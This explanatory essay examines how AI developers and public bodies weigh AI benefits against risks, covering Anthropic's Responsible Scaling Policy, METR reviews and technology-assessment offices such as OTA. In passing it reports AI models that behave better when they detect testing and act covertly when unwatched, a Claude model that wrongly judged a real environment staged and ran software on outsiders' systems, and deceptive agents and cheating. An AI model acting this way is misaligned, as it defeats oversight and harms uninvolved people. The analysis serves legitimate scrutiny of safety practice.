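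AI systems may also recognise tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models behaved better when they detected that they were being evaluated, and took more covert actions when they believed nobody was watching. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. Apollo wants evaluators to have deeper access to models' internal workings so they do not have to rely on behaviour alone.

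A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. As a result, it published software that ran on 15 systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. Teaching models that they are often in simulations could therefore make them less careful in the real world.

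Evaluators increasingly use AI to produce evidence about AI safety. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that the model probably was not doing so, and also uncovered many cases of cheating.

People could not have done all the analysis of the Hugging Face incident themselves. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks, not counting some 1,300 much longer transcripts. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive,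 though the researchers found no evidence that the analyst had obscured this intentionally.

Using more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of problems will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they have the same blind spots. Investigators could reduce this problem by using models from several developers and having people check a random sample, but they would need permission to share confidential records with those models. In this case, OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions, but they could not run their own tests on the unreleased model that was mainly responsible.

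## Can AI developers judge whether their own benefits justify the risks?

AI developers do most of the risk assessment of their own models and usually decide how much of the evidence outsiders can see. Anthropic's assessments resemble the periodic reports that drug companies write. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing regular Risk Reports, each explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the risks.

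### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed.

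In each report, Anthropic must describe how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what they can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work. It must also disclose noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from what it had said before. It assesses the absolute risk from each threat, then makes an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination", in which it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

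Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' systems. If it judges the absolute risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on this marginal-risk argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, normally make the final decision. In certain cases others also have a say, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board.

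| Situation | Who approves or reviews the report |
|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then inform the board and the trust |
| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | The board and the trust must also approve it |
| The report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is significantly redacted | At least one outside reviewer must assess it |
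| The trust asks for an outside review | An outside reviewer assesses the report or part of it, in public or in private |

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted report on less capable models therefore needs no outside review unless the trust requests one. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but cannot block a decision.

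### What version 3.0 dropped

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, contained "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, such as protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote these recommendations but does not promise to follow them on its own.

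Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote in later versions let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without their help.

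Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 makes such a declaration less burdensome, but Anthropic still decides when to make it.

Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, the case that worries Anthropic most. The company says it may still choose to pause.

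Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the change broke promises that people had relied on, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's changelog partly supports this description, since it lists five versions between February and July 2026.

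### The reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 was the first under the new policy. The second, published on 14 August, described the situation as of 15 July.

| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model covered | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Model 2", for internal use only |
| Risk from misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI's role in Anthropic's research | Far from able to automate it fully | Makes it significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
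| Conclusion | Development passes a "societal cost-benefit test" | The same |

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, including those in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The company later attributed the change to increased uncertainty. It was slightly less confident in its reasons for thinking its models safe, but had not concluded that they had become dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company was not slowing development broadly.

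For misalignment, the August report treats the expected harm as a sum over several kinds of misalignment. Each term has three factors:

probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe hidden fault and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.2% of the harm from a full catastrophe. Now suppose the model is good at acting covertly. Tests are more likely to miss the fault and monitoring is more likely to miss its effects, so the figures might be 5% and 60%. The expected harm rises to 3%, 15 times as much. Anthropic's first claim is therefore that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and it acknowledges that several later claims would fail if this one did.

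Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that claim for now but doubts some of the others. Anthropic argues, for instance, that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably get caught. Mowshowitz replies that the company missed its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search. Mowshowitz also criticises the report for leaving cyberattacks out of the main threats and for assuming that a list of eight specific pathways to disaster is enough. Mowshowitz is still grateful for the report, because Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to, including an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

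### The missing biological filter

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, which may have been the most serious disclosure.

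Anthropic published the February report during those eleven months. It rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and listed real-time classifiers among its main protections. Part of the basis for that rating was therefore wrong at the time. The danger may have been small, since contractors are a much narrower group than the public, but a reader of the report could not have discovered the gap.

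The policy's rule on disclosing past deviations did help here, because Anthropic reported the lapse in its next Risk Report. A report that described only current safeguards could have omitted it. But the disclosure came months after the lapse had ended, so a company also needs routine checks to find out that a filter is off.

### Which benefits count?

The February report has more than 100 pages, about four of them on benefits. The overall assessment and the risk-benefit determination together fill less than one page. Anthropic's summary bases the conclusion on the risks being low and on continued development keeping the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities". The section on benefits covers especially useful applications of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about the technology. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*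 (2026) covers the August report, which reached the same cost-benefit conclusion and again had a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company.

The main benefit is thus Anthropic's own place at the frontier. This could be a real benefit if a more careful developer influences the others. But it is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. It also applies equally to every model the company might build, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. It would be more useful to consider what people would lose if Anthropic held back one particular model for three months. The company can evidently decide model by model, since it chose not to release Model 2.

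Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, clinic dashboards built with Claude flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

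These uses are promising, but the figures mostly measure activity. They do not show how many patients recovered because help arrived sooner, or how much of this work people could have done with a rival's model.

The risks and benefits being compared also differ in scope. Risk Reports cover only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other harms, such as ordinary misuse, in separate documents. If the benefits include everyday uses of Claude, the comparison should also count everyday harms.

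### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

The policy's hardest test so far is AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to check each model, and dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive faster.

In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could replace researchers.

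Version 3.4 of the policy defines two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

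The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. This reading is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the change narrowed the definition and took effect one week before the coverage date of the report that applied it.

The public version of the August report stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Although "less than two" was literally true, "about two" would have been much more informative.

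METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a model can reach before becoming dangerous. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

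The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed about 11 weeks of access to internal data and around 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the increase. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In one analysis, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

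Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a figure of about 1.4. Ord argues that one large training run caused a single jump in the scores, which should not count as a lasting increase in speed. METR had other evidence for its estimate, but the public cannot examine most of it.

A threshold of exactly two is a poor trigger when the estimate is this uncertain. If Anthropic waits until it is confident that the figure exceeds two, it will probably act late. It could instead prepare when the estimate reaches 1.5 and act fully once two is within the plausible range. This would cause more false alarms, but most of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold, such as better security and closer monitoring, would be useful anyway.

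On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Rodriguez notes that the company had not said what it would do next, beyond evaluating the implications. After such a declaration, the policy calls for work on several security and monitoring projects but does not require a pause. It also requires outside review of any significantly redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold.

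Faster progress also means that more changes between reports. Anthropic's first two reports were almost six months apart. At twice the earlier pace of progress, Anthropic would need to report twice as often for each report to cover the same amount of change.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Readers therefore know that more evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

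Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about.

This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding summary figures such as the 1.97, from which a rival could learn little about how to speed up. Developers also have both commercial and safety reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular case. An independent person with full access could check that each redaction had a safety reason, and under the policy, compulsory outside reviewers are asked to judge whether redactions are justified.

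### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts more emphasis on controlling the development process. The company now prepares safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

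OpenAI has also paused some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also requires this review before large-scale internal use.

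Neither approach centres on an explicit comparison of benefits and risks. Someone can accept a safety case without asking how valuable the system is. The advantage is that a company cannot excuse a weak safety argument by predicting enormous benefits. But calling a system acceptably safe still involves a judgement about benefits, since people accept more risk from a more valuable product, as they do with medicines. Anthropic makes that judgement publicly, though so far only briefly.

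The three companies could learn from one another. Reviews at each stage would catch dangers that a report every six months might miss. OpenAI's halt system allows an assessment to take effect directly. A regular public report like Anthropic's would let outsiders see how the judgements change over time.

### If others will go ahead anyway

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause mainly because one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided, among other conditions, that it publicly acknowledges the adjustment and remains more protective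 than the rival. Google DeepMind has written that some precautions are worth much less to society if other developers do not adopt them.

The argument that a model adds no risk when similar models are available can be correct for each developer and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose that five developers offer models that could help someone start a pandemic, and that there is a 10% chance of this happening each year as long as at least one of the models is available. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance remains 10%, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero.

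Suppose also that each model brings 2 units of benefit that the others could not replace, and that a pandemic would cause a loss of 500. Each of the five developers compares a benefit of 2 with no added risk, concludes that its model is justified, and proceeds. Together they produce benefits of 10 and an expected loss of 50, so the industry as a whole fails the same test.

The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a developer's agents can escape from its own computers whether or not a rival has similar agents. If five developers each have an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, that chance falls to 7.8%, so its decision removes almost a fifth of the risk.

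How much a developer would reduce the total risk by stopping depends on how it affects its rivals. If its progress makes the other four hurry, so that their risks are 2.5% each instead of 2%, the total with all five is 11.4%. Stopping would reduce it to 7.8%, twice the reduction in the simpler case. But if the developer's safety research keeps its rivals' risks at 2%, and they would rise to 2.5% without it, the total is 9.6% whether it stays or leaves. Anthropic's case for continuing therefore rests on the claim that it lowers other developers' risks by more than it raises them by making those developers hurry. That may be true, but nobody has measured either effect.

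OpenAI's pauses provide a little evidence on whether a company can stop alone. In September, it paused for 11 days without waiting for its competitors. A short pause to fix a specific problem hurts a company far less than an indefinite one, so this does not refute Anthropic's argument. But it does show that "others will continue" is no reason to keep going while engineers repair a particular fault.

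Anthropic's policy partly protects against abuse of the argument. The company has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small, and the board and the trust must approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk. These rules are useful, but the extra analysis begins only after Anthropic has concluded that the industry's risk is high. Williams and Freund also point out that a company that believes collective action is the main problem should press harder for regulation.

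### Conflicts of interest

A developer that decides its benefits do not justify the risks may have to give up revenue, investment and its lead over competitors. The people who write and approve its reports may own shares in it or have spent years on its models. Even if they are honest, they can give themselves the benefit of the doubt on such uncertain questions. Williams and Freund write that under Anthropic's policy, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

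Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will probably change the threshold, and that if a model seems dangerous without crossing one, the developer will probably act as if it had. This flexibility may produce sensible decisions, but it gives outsiders little to rely on, because a threshold is most useful when the developer would prefer to ignore it.

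The record so far is mixed. Anthropic appears better at reporting facts that count against it than at drawing unwelcome conclusions from them. It raised its own misalignment rating, disclosed an embarrassing failure of its biological safeguards, and gave METR more data than METR had expected. METR agreed that the risks it examined were low. But Anthropic's public wording on acceleration was more reassuring than the private evidence, and an important safeguard was partly off while the company was citing it.

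Outside reviewers reduce the problem if they have enough access and independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the August report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer whose work can be vetoed has a reason to be tactful, and readers would never see a review that a company had blocked. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for these assessments, according to KSL, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, and METR needs both for its other research too.

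Anthropic could do more without waiting for new laws. Williams and Freund suggest that it require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, commit minimum staff or funding to its safety goals, and promise work to independent reviewers so that more of them can establish themselves. The trust could also use its existing power to request an outside review. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

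Drug companies have similar conflicts of interest, but a regulator can overrule them. Anthropic's reviewers can disagree publicly, but its executives can still proceed.

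## Which public bodies keep watch on benefits and risks?

Some public bodies study a technology's benefits and risks and report to decision-makers, but have no power to decide themselves. They have no product to sell, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that AI developers face when judging their own models. However, politicians can ignore them or stop funding them. In 1995, the US Congress stopped funding the best-known one, its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

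### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. At the time, Congress depended heavily on the executive branch for technical advice, even about that branch's own projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA was to provide early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it.

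A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. Staff wrote a proposal, and OTA's board voted on it. The project team then reviewed existing research, hired contractors for particular questions and met several times with an advisory panel. OTA deliberately filled these panels with experts and interested parties who disagreed. Panel members criticised the drafts but did not have to endorse the final report. A full study typically took one to two years, and it set out options for Congress without recommending one.

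The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took most of a decade to win Congress's trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by Erica Goldman, recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

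In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace bombs. The manufacturers called the idea costly and ineffective. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* reports that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought the markers could help police but had real concerns about their safety and cost. Congress decided not to require them. It might well have done the same without OTA's study, since the manufacturers were already lobbying against the requirement.

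The evidence of OTA's influence is better for lie detectors, which Congress restricted against their promoters' wishes and for a reason OTA had supplied. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely to find out who was leaking secrets. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably tell whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the expansion while it considered the evidence, and drew on the study again when it restricted private employers' use of lie detectors in 1988.

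### Why did Congress close it?

In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half the respondents found OTA "very" useful and none found it "not useful", but it closed in 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and OTA cost about $22 million a year. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, attributes the closure partly to the conservative wave led by Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House. Critics also complained that OTA's studies took too long and duplicated other people's work.

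Goldman thinks OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it, which fits the political explanation. Apart from the board and the director, only committee chairs could request a study, so most of the 535 members had never requested one. When party leaders looked for something to cut, few members had a personal reason to defend OTA.

Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only when it is credible (technically sound), legitimate (produced by a fair process) and salient (able to answer the question decision-makers have at the time). Improving one of these often makes another worse. OTA's quarrelsome advisory panels and long reviews made its work more credible and legitimate, but its studies were not salient if they arrived after Congress had voted.

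Slow studies are even less useful for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow between 6-fold and 23-fold during an 18-month study, and the final report would describe much weaker systems than the ones on the market.

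### What Congress and European parliaments have now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over some of OTA's work in 2002. The Congressional Research Service counts only 16 GAO technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, whereas OTA had produced about 750 reports of various kinds in 23 years. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science and technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. It now publishes short briefings as well as full assessments. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration for advice, and the academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO's capacity.

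Several European parliaments set up their own technology assessment offices in the 1980s and still have them. In Britain, a small staff writes briefings of a few pages for members of both houses. The German parliament contracts the work out to a research institute. In France, members of parliament carry out the studies themselves, with help from scientists, so at least some of those who vote on a subject have spent months studying it.

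A French study of nuclear waste led to one of the clearest examples of continuous assessment. In 1990, after local protests had stopped work on possible burial sites, the parliamentary office asked one of its members, Christian Bataille, to investigate. The law that followed in 1991 postponed a final choice and ordered 15 years of research into three methods, with an independent commission reporting on progress every year. It also required parliament to return to the question afterwards. In 2006 parliament chose deep burial, on the condition that it remain reversible for at least a century. The study influenced this decision because its author could also write the law. The waste could stay in temporary storage during the research, but the same timetable would be far too slow for AI.

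### The attempt to revive OTA

On 29 October 2026, five members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the bill would only amend it. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, a bipartisan board would still approve major studies, but any member could ask for technical help without the board's permission and get an answer within 14 days. The office would also look for emerging technologies that Congress had not yet asked about. Each year it would publish how many requests came from each party.

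These changes address the lack of demand that Goldman describes, because every member could become a customer. Two weeks is too short to bring together a panel of opponents and reconcile their evidence, so the quick answers will be less reliable than OTA's studies were. They could still be better than what members get now. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies often fill the gap in members' technical knowledge.

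The bill's chances look poor. According to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, Congress had only about two months left to pass it, and similar bills had failed in earlier sessions. The bill also specifies no funding. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, about what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025.

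### Asking the public, and starting earlier

The US Office of Technology Assessment consulted experts and interest groups. In participatory technology assessment, organizers also ask ordinary people what they hope for and fear from a technology. The Danish Board of Technology developed the best-known method, the consensus conference, in the late 1980s. About 15 laypeople study the subject over two weekends and choose questions for experts. They then question the experts in public for several days and write a report for parliament and the press.

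The first Danish conference, in 1987, covered genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The lay panel opposed public funding for the genetic modification of animals, and parliament left such projects out of its first biotechnology research programme. Parliament might have done so anyway, but it learned from the conference what informed citizens wanted before the money was spent. However, fifteen volunteers cannot represent a whole country, and their conclusions may depend on which experts they hear. The Danish board lost its regular state funding after a government decision in late 2011 and continues as an independent foundation.

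"Real-time" technology assessment tries to solve the timing problem by studying social effects while scientists and engineers are still designing the technology. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed it in 2002. Their approach combines four activities:

- studying how society responded to similar technologies in the past
- mapping who is doing which research, and with whose money
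- tracking what the public and researchers think as the technology develops
- working with researchers and the public on possible futures and on the choices still open.

Suppose a laboratory is designing a sensor that records a patient's movements at home. A social scientist working with the engineers might learn from patients that they would accept an alarm after a fall but not continuous recording. The engineers could then store only the alarms. This change is small during design but expensive after hospitals have bought thousands of sensors.

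This is a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma when a change in design can prevent the harm, but it depends on researchers letting outsiders in. American universities tried it with nanotechnology, largely with public money. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel. These companies can refuse to let outsiders in.

In 2024 the OECD combined several of these ideas in a framework for the "anticipatory governance" of emerging technologies. It has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, public and stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes technology assessment, forecasting and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). A government could use the framework to find gaps, such as having good forecasters but no way to revise its rules when a forecast changes.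 But the framework is only advice, and it gives no formula for weighing benefits against harms. Its effect is hard to measure because governments were already doing many of these things.

### The UN panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first permanent UN body for assessing AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August. It gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

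The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can issue thematic briefs in between. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military uses, so it cannot help governments assess some of the most dangerous ways they use AI themselves.

The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and other groups. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue makes no binding rules. Its co-chairs write a summary, and after the second meeting governments are to seek "common understandings" on their priorities.

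Political agreement on the panel had ended by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members. The United States demanded a vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

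The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In September it issued its first thematic brief, on loss of control and the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened about two months earlier. A full report is due in 2027.

### Benefits beside risks

The preliminary report promises a "balanced" analysis, which the panel defines as evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. Its findings cover seven domains:

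- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

Benefits and risks appear beside each other throughout, as in these examples:

| Subject | Benefit | Risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
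| Education | In a trial in Türkiye, an AI tutor that gave guided hints raised pupils' practice scores by 127% | Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot practised better but did poorly in a later test |
| Health | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease | A translation into Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" |
| Software security | The makers of Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20–30 a month in 2025 | Attackers can use the same ability to find bugs and exploit them |
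| Work | Studies found gains in well-defined writing, coding and consulting tasks | Employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among young US workers in exposed jobs, but hardly changed in Denmark |

The UN's scientific panel on AI does not judge whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the panel for putting both in the same framework and for avoiding a simple choice between restricting AI and encouraging it.

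The panel is right not to calculate a total for a whole field such as education. The Turkish trial compared two AI tools and found that one taught better than the other. An average for "AI in education" would hide that difference from a school deciding which to buy. Countries also differ too much for one balance to suit them all. The screening in India saved people's sight because a network of clinics could treat those who tested positive, and the same software would do little good without such clinics.

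A government deciding on a particular product still needs to compare the benefits with the risks, and the report often lacks the figures for that. For example, the number of Firefox bugs fixed does not measure how many attacks the fixes prevented. The panel could say which missing measurement would matter most in each case without telling any government what to do.

The panel's descriptions already come close to recommendations. The panel writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and it calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That may be good advice, though the UN created the panel that gives it.

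### Other ways to watch AI

The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. It gives little space to benefits, so it supplies only the risk side of a risk-benefit assessment, though in more technical detail than the UN panel does. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

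The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, produces new evidence by testing AI models, often before their release. Its staff check, for example, whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, and they try to get round its safeguards. The United States and several other countries have similar institutes.

In 2025, tests by the British institute and its American counterpart found weaknesses in safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies fixed many of them. A literature review could not have found these weaknesses because nobody had yet published them. But the British institute relies mostly on voluntary agreements for access. It also does not measure a model's benefits, so its findings cannot show whether those benefits justify the remaining risk.

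People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The IPCC takes five to eight years to complete a full round of reports, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily reject it afterwards. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for negotiating the climate treaty they signed in 1992.

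| Body | Main product | Covers benefits? | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (closed in 1995) | Studies for Congress, with policy options | Yes | One to two years per study |
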